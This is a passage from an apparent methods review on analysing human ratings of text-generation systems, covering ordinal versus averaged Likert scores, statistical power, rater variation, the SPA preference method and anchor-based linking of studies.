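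Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking whether the spacing of the scale points could change which system has the higher average, by counting the ratings at or below each point. None of A's responses got a 3 or lower, compared with 40% of B's, which favours A. But all of A's got a 4 or lower, compared with 40% of B's, which favours B. A system that is ahead at some points and behind at none has the higher average however the points are spaced. Statisticians call this pattern stochastic dominance. Schnuerch and colleagues add that rank-based tests, often recommended for ordinal data, don't solve the problem, because they also reduce each set of ratings to one overall tendency.

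### When averaging does little harm

Huh and Gim (2025), in *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*, use simulations to defend averaging Likert ratings. They generated continuous opinions, converted them to ratings on scales with two to seven points, and compared groups with ordinary t-tests. When the groups were equal, the false positive rate was about 5%, as it should be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a study needed 1,600 people per group with the continuous opinions and 2,455 with a two-point scale. Using a scale with five or more points instead of the continuous opinions increased the required sample by less than 10%.

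However, Huh and Gim converted the opinions by dividing the range into equal intervals. Their simulations therefore show that having only five points does little harm when the steps are equal, which critics doubt is the case.

Belz and Kow's experiments offer some evidence on the steps themselves. If raters had treated the seven labelled points as very unequal, the sources' averages should have drifted away from those on the unmarked line, yet the two correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. (Raters may not use a line evenly either.)

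Averaging is fairly safe when the scale has at least five points, the ratings don't pile up at one end, and the spread of ratings is similar across systems. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), in which viewers rated video captions from 1 to 7, argues that linear and ordinal models should give similar results because its ratings show little skew and few are at the extremes. It also repeats its three main analyses with ordinal models, a check that other studies can easily copy.

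Statisticians disagree more about summed ratings of several statements than about ratings on a single question. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), researchers largely agree that ratings on a single question should not be analysed as if the steps between them were equal. Yet in the 94 papers it reviewed from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps. Nearly half of those (154) were tests that many people consider safe for ordinal data, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which assumes equal steps because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

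### How an ordinal model works

An ordinal model assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and gives a 1 if that impression falls below a first threshold, a 2 if it falls between the first and second, and so on. The steps between thresholds need not be equal.

In an example from Syiem and Velloso, 10% of the ratings are 1s. On a standard bell curve, 10% of values are below −1.28, so that is the first threshold. If another 15% of the ratings are 2s, the second threshold is −0.67, because 25% of values are below it. The table continues the example with invented shares for the other points, then shows the expected ratings for a second system that is 0.3 standard deviations better.

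| Rating | First system | Upper threshold | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.28 | 6% |
| 2 | 15% | −0.67 | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 22% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.84 | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | none | 29% |

Here a rating of 2 covers 0.61 units of quality and a rating of 4 covers 0.84. In practice, the software estimates the thresholds and the difference of 0.3 from the ratings.

Ratings also depend on the rater and on the input, such as the conversation or article that the systems worked from. A mixed-effects model includes both:

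P(rating ≤ c) = Φ(τ_c − (system + rater + rater's taste + input + system's luck with the input))

- Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value, and τ_c is the threshold above point c.
- "System" is the quality difference that the researcher wants to know.
- "Rater" is a person's general leniency, and "rater's taste" is their extra liking for one system.
- "Input" is how well all the systems do on that input, and the last term is how well this one does on it in particular.

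The model treats the raters and inputs as samples and estimates how much the raters vary and how much the inputs vary. Steen and Markert used a version with a slightly different curve in their evaluation of summaries. Their simulations showed how often tests that don't account for raters' tastes find differences that don't exist.

In the standard model, raters can differ in leniency, but the distances between thresholds are the same for all of them. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, and a shift in leniency can't describe that difference.

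Researchers can also lose the benefit of an ordinal model by subtracting ratings before they fit it, because subtraction treats the difference between a 5 and a 4 as equal to the difference between a 2 and a 1. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), for example, applied an ordinal model to the difference between each person's ratings of a language model's answers and of a human's.

Changing the statistical model can reverse a result. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke compare the ratings of two films. A model that treats the ratings as evenly spaced clearly puts one film ahead, while an ordinal model, which fits the ratings much better, clearly puts the other ahead. They warn that an analysis that assumes even spacing cannot reliably detect this problem. The ordinal model, however, assumes that the opinions behind the ratings follow a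 bell curve. When one system has a larger share of ratings above some points on the scale but a smaller share above others, a differently shaped curve could put the systems in a different order.

### How many ratings does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that 69% of the Likert-type experiments in 41 conference papers used 100 texts or fewer, most often with three ratings per text. In its simulations with typical variation between raters, 100 texts and three ratings were too few unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The four summarisers in Tang and colleagues' CNN/DailyMail test differed by at most 0.16.

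Those simulations treated ratings as evenly spaced. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, repeated them with ordinal data. To get realistic thresholds and amounts of variation, they fitted ordinal models to several sets of real ratings, including ratings of chatbot responses, summaries and restaurant descriptions. They then simulated comparisons of two systems with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and three or ten ratings per text. They ran 100 simulated experiments for each combination and analysed each with both a linear and an ordinal mixed-effects model.

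The ordinal model always had more power than the linear model, especially when raters varied a lot and the difference between systems was small. It did about as well with 50 texts as the linear model did with 100. In nine of 12 cases in the real data, the difference between systems was less than three quarters of the distance between neighbouring thresholds. A study with 100 texts and three ratings per text needed an ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the raters varied unusually little. Howcroft and Rieser conclude that most human evaluations are too small for the differences they typically look for.

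The estimate that an ordinal analysis needs only half as many texts may be too optimistic. An ordinal model generated the data, so the ordinal analysis was bound to fit. Howcroft and Rieser also corrected the linear model's p-values for the small number of raters, but the ordinal software's usual p-values have no such correction and are therefore a little too low. With 50 texts per system, three ratings each and 25 texts per rater, there are only 12 raters. Howcroft and Rieser didn't simulate two equal systems, which would have revealed any excess of false alarms. Ordinal models are still a sensible default, since they take no extra resources to run, but a team shouldn't halve its sample because of this result.

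Detecting very small differences takes far more data with any model, because halving the difference quadruples the number of judgements needed. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of one point out of 100 in WMT's translation scores takes 10,000 judgements, even with perfect raters.

Rating more texts doesn't help if the raters disagree about the systems. Sadab and Sakhawat re-examined their own evaluation of eight language models that summarised the emotion of a sentence in emojis (*Two Emojis of Difference*, 2026). Three people rated every model on 290 Bangla sentences, from 1 to 5. The usual significance test found differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated the three people as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant. Leaving out one rater at a time changed the winner in two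 of the three cases.

Three raters are too few to show that the models were equally good. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 looks too low, because they seem to treat the gaps between the models' averages as real differences in quality, although the raters' different tastes alone would be expected to produce gaps at least as large.

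### Do average ratings show what people prefer?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue more broadly against averaging ratings. They treat a system as a lottery whose prizes are texts. A higher average rating shows that people prefer one lottery to another only if several assumptions hold, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that these often fail.

**Raters see the steps as equal.** Nobody can verify this, and standardising a rater's scores doesn't fix unequal steps.

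Rounding can reverse the ranking of two systems, even when the rater rounds both systems' scores the same way. Suppose a rater's true opinions run from 0 to 5 and they always round up to a whole number. System X writes two texts worth 3.0 and 4.0, and system Y writes two worth 2.1 and 4.1. X is better on average, by 3.5 to 3.1. But the ratings are 3 and 4 for X and 3 and 5 for Y, so Y has the higher average rating, by 4.0 to 3.5.

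Such reversals are possible, as the proof shows, but they should be rare in large samples. If opinions of each system follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only half a point, rounding shifts the gap between the averages by less than 0.01 of a point. Reversals are more likely when the texts are nearly all alike or the ratings cluster at one end of the scale.

**Averaging assumes that good texts can make up for bad ones.** The theory requires that someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X if both systems have the same small chance of producing a third kind of text. If that text is so offensive that neither system is usable, the preference disappears, but X still has the higher average. This is a serious problem for public chatbots. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, because a system can win most of them and still occasionally fail disastrously.

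Averaging assumes that different raters' scores are comparable. Suppose one rater gives X 90 and Y 50, and two others each give X 60 and Y 70. X wins on average, by 70 to 63, although two of the three raters prefer Y. This result is fair if the first rater's preference is stronger, but not if they just use more of the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that scores can be combined if all raters agree on the best and worst possible texts and give them the same two scores. Translators could come close to meeting this condition with a correct and an incorrect reference translation, but there is no single best story or chatbot response.

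For tasks with clear right answers, they recommend continuous scales with a reference at each end. For open-ended tasks they propose system-level probabilistic assessment, or SPA:

1. Each rater reads several outputs from each system, written for the same prompts.
2. The rater estimates the percentage chance that one system is a better writer than the other.
3. The researcher averages the estimates and tests whether the result differs from 50%.

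Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA on stories written by people and by four versions of GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). Ninety crowdworkers each read stories for five prompts and evaluated them with both SPA and a five-point scale. They expected larger models to do better than smaller ones, people to beat Ada, and people and Davinci to tie.

| Comparison | Expected result | SPA, chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
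|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| People and Ada | people | 58.0% | 0.82 |
| People and Davinci | tie | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

At the 10% significance level used in the paper, SPA gives five expected results and the ratings give two. At the usual 5% level, SPA no longer separates people from Ada, and the ratings no longer separate people from Davinci. The counts are then four for SPA and three for the ratings.

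The average ratings also put all four models in the expected order, but they were too imprecise to make two of the comparisons significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject this explanation because they calculate a power of nearly 100% at the observed differences. That can't be right for those two comparisons, because a test that only just reaches significance has a power of about 50% at the observed difference, and one that falls short has less.

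The tie between human-written and Davinci text is also a doubtful standard, since it comes from a study in which people couldn't tell the two apart but might still have preferred one.

System-level probabilistic assessment (SPA) separated neighbouring models better than the ratings did, so it is worth trying. Part of the gain may come from asking raters to compare systems directly, which the rating task didn't do. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that SPA doesn't measure how much better a system is and that some raters misunderstand probabilities. SPA also needs many different raters, because each person contributes only one estimate per pair of systems.

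Nobody seems to have replied directly to their argument. The general defence of averaging addresses the worry about coarse scales, but not the points about disastrous outputs or raters who use different ranges.

### What each kind of score supports

| Score | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Average Likert-type rating | a reading against the labels | "20% better" |
| Magnitude estimate | order, and ratios if raters really judged ratios | "twice as good" without a check |
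| Best-worst score | order and relative distance within one set of items | "good enough", or a comparison with another set |
| SPA estimate | how likely people are to prefer a system | how much better it is |

If 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", an average of 3.6 means that responses were typically between fair and good. The average should come with the share of ratings at each point, because a system that gets half 5s and half 3s has the same average as one that gets all 4s, but the two would feel very different to use.

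A magnitude estimate of 200 against a reference of 100 shows that raters thought the text was better, but not that it was twice as good, because there are doubts about whether people can judge quality in ratios. A team that wants to report ratios could repeat the task with a different reference and see whether the ratios stay the same. It should also calculate them before standardising the scores.

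With best-worst scaling, a gap of 0.6 between two items' scores suggests a clearer difference than a gap of 0.1 in the same study. The counting score is less informative near its limits, though, because an item that raters always pick as best scores 1 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the others.

### Linking scores from separate studies

Scores from two studies are hard to compare because one group of raters may be harsher than the other. Practice questions or a baseline summary could give raters a common standard, but none of the studies discussed in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (2024) mentions using either.

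Researchers can link two studies by including some of the same items, called anchors, in both. Suppose 25 anchor responses average 3.4 in January and 3.0 in June. The June raters were about 0.4 points harsher, so a new chatbot that averages 4.0 in June would have averaged about 4.4 in January. If the change varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average change is 0.5 / √25, or 0.1, so the true shift could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

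Anchors also work for comparisons. Suppose chatbots A, B and C had Bradley-Terry strengths of 0.69, 0 and −0.69 in one study, and a second study compares a new chatbot, D, with stored responses from A and C.

| Chatbot | First study | Second study | Second study, plus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | | |
| C (anchor) | −0.69 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| D | | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Adding 0.5 to the second study's strengths returns both anchors to their original values. D's strength is then 1.2, so the model predicts that people would prefer D to B 77% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. For best-worst scaling, where old and new items have to share tuples, researchers should link the logit scores, because counting scores can't go above 1 even if the new items are much better.

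The anchors should be saved texts with the conversations they belong to, since a company may update a chatbot without changing its name. They should also cover the whole range of quality. If every anchor is poor, the link provides little information about how the raters judge excellent responses.

Linking assumes that the two groups of raters differ only in their standards, and the anchors can help test this assumption. If the anchor scores all move by about the same amount, it is reasonable to shift all the new scores to compensate. If long anchor responses gain half a point and short ones lose half a point, the new raters value different things, and no single correction will make the two sets of scores comparable.
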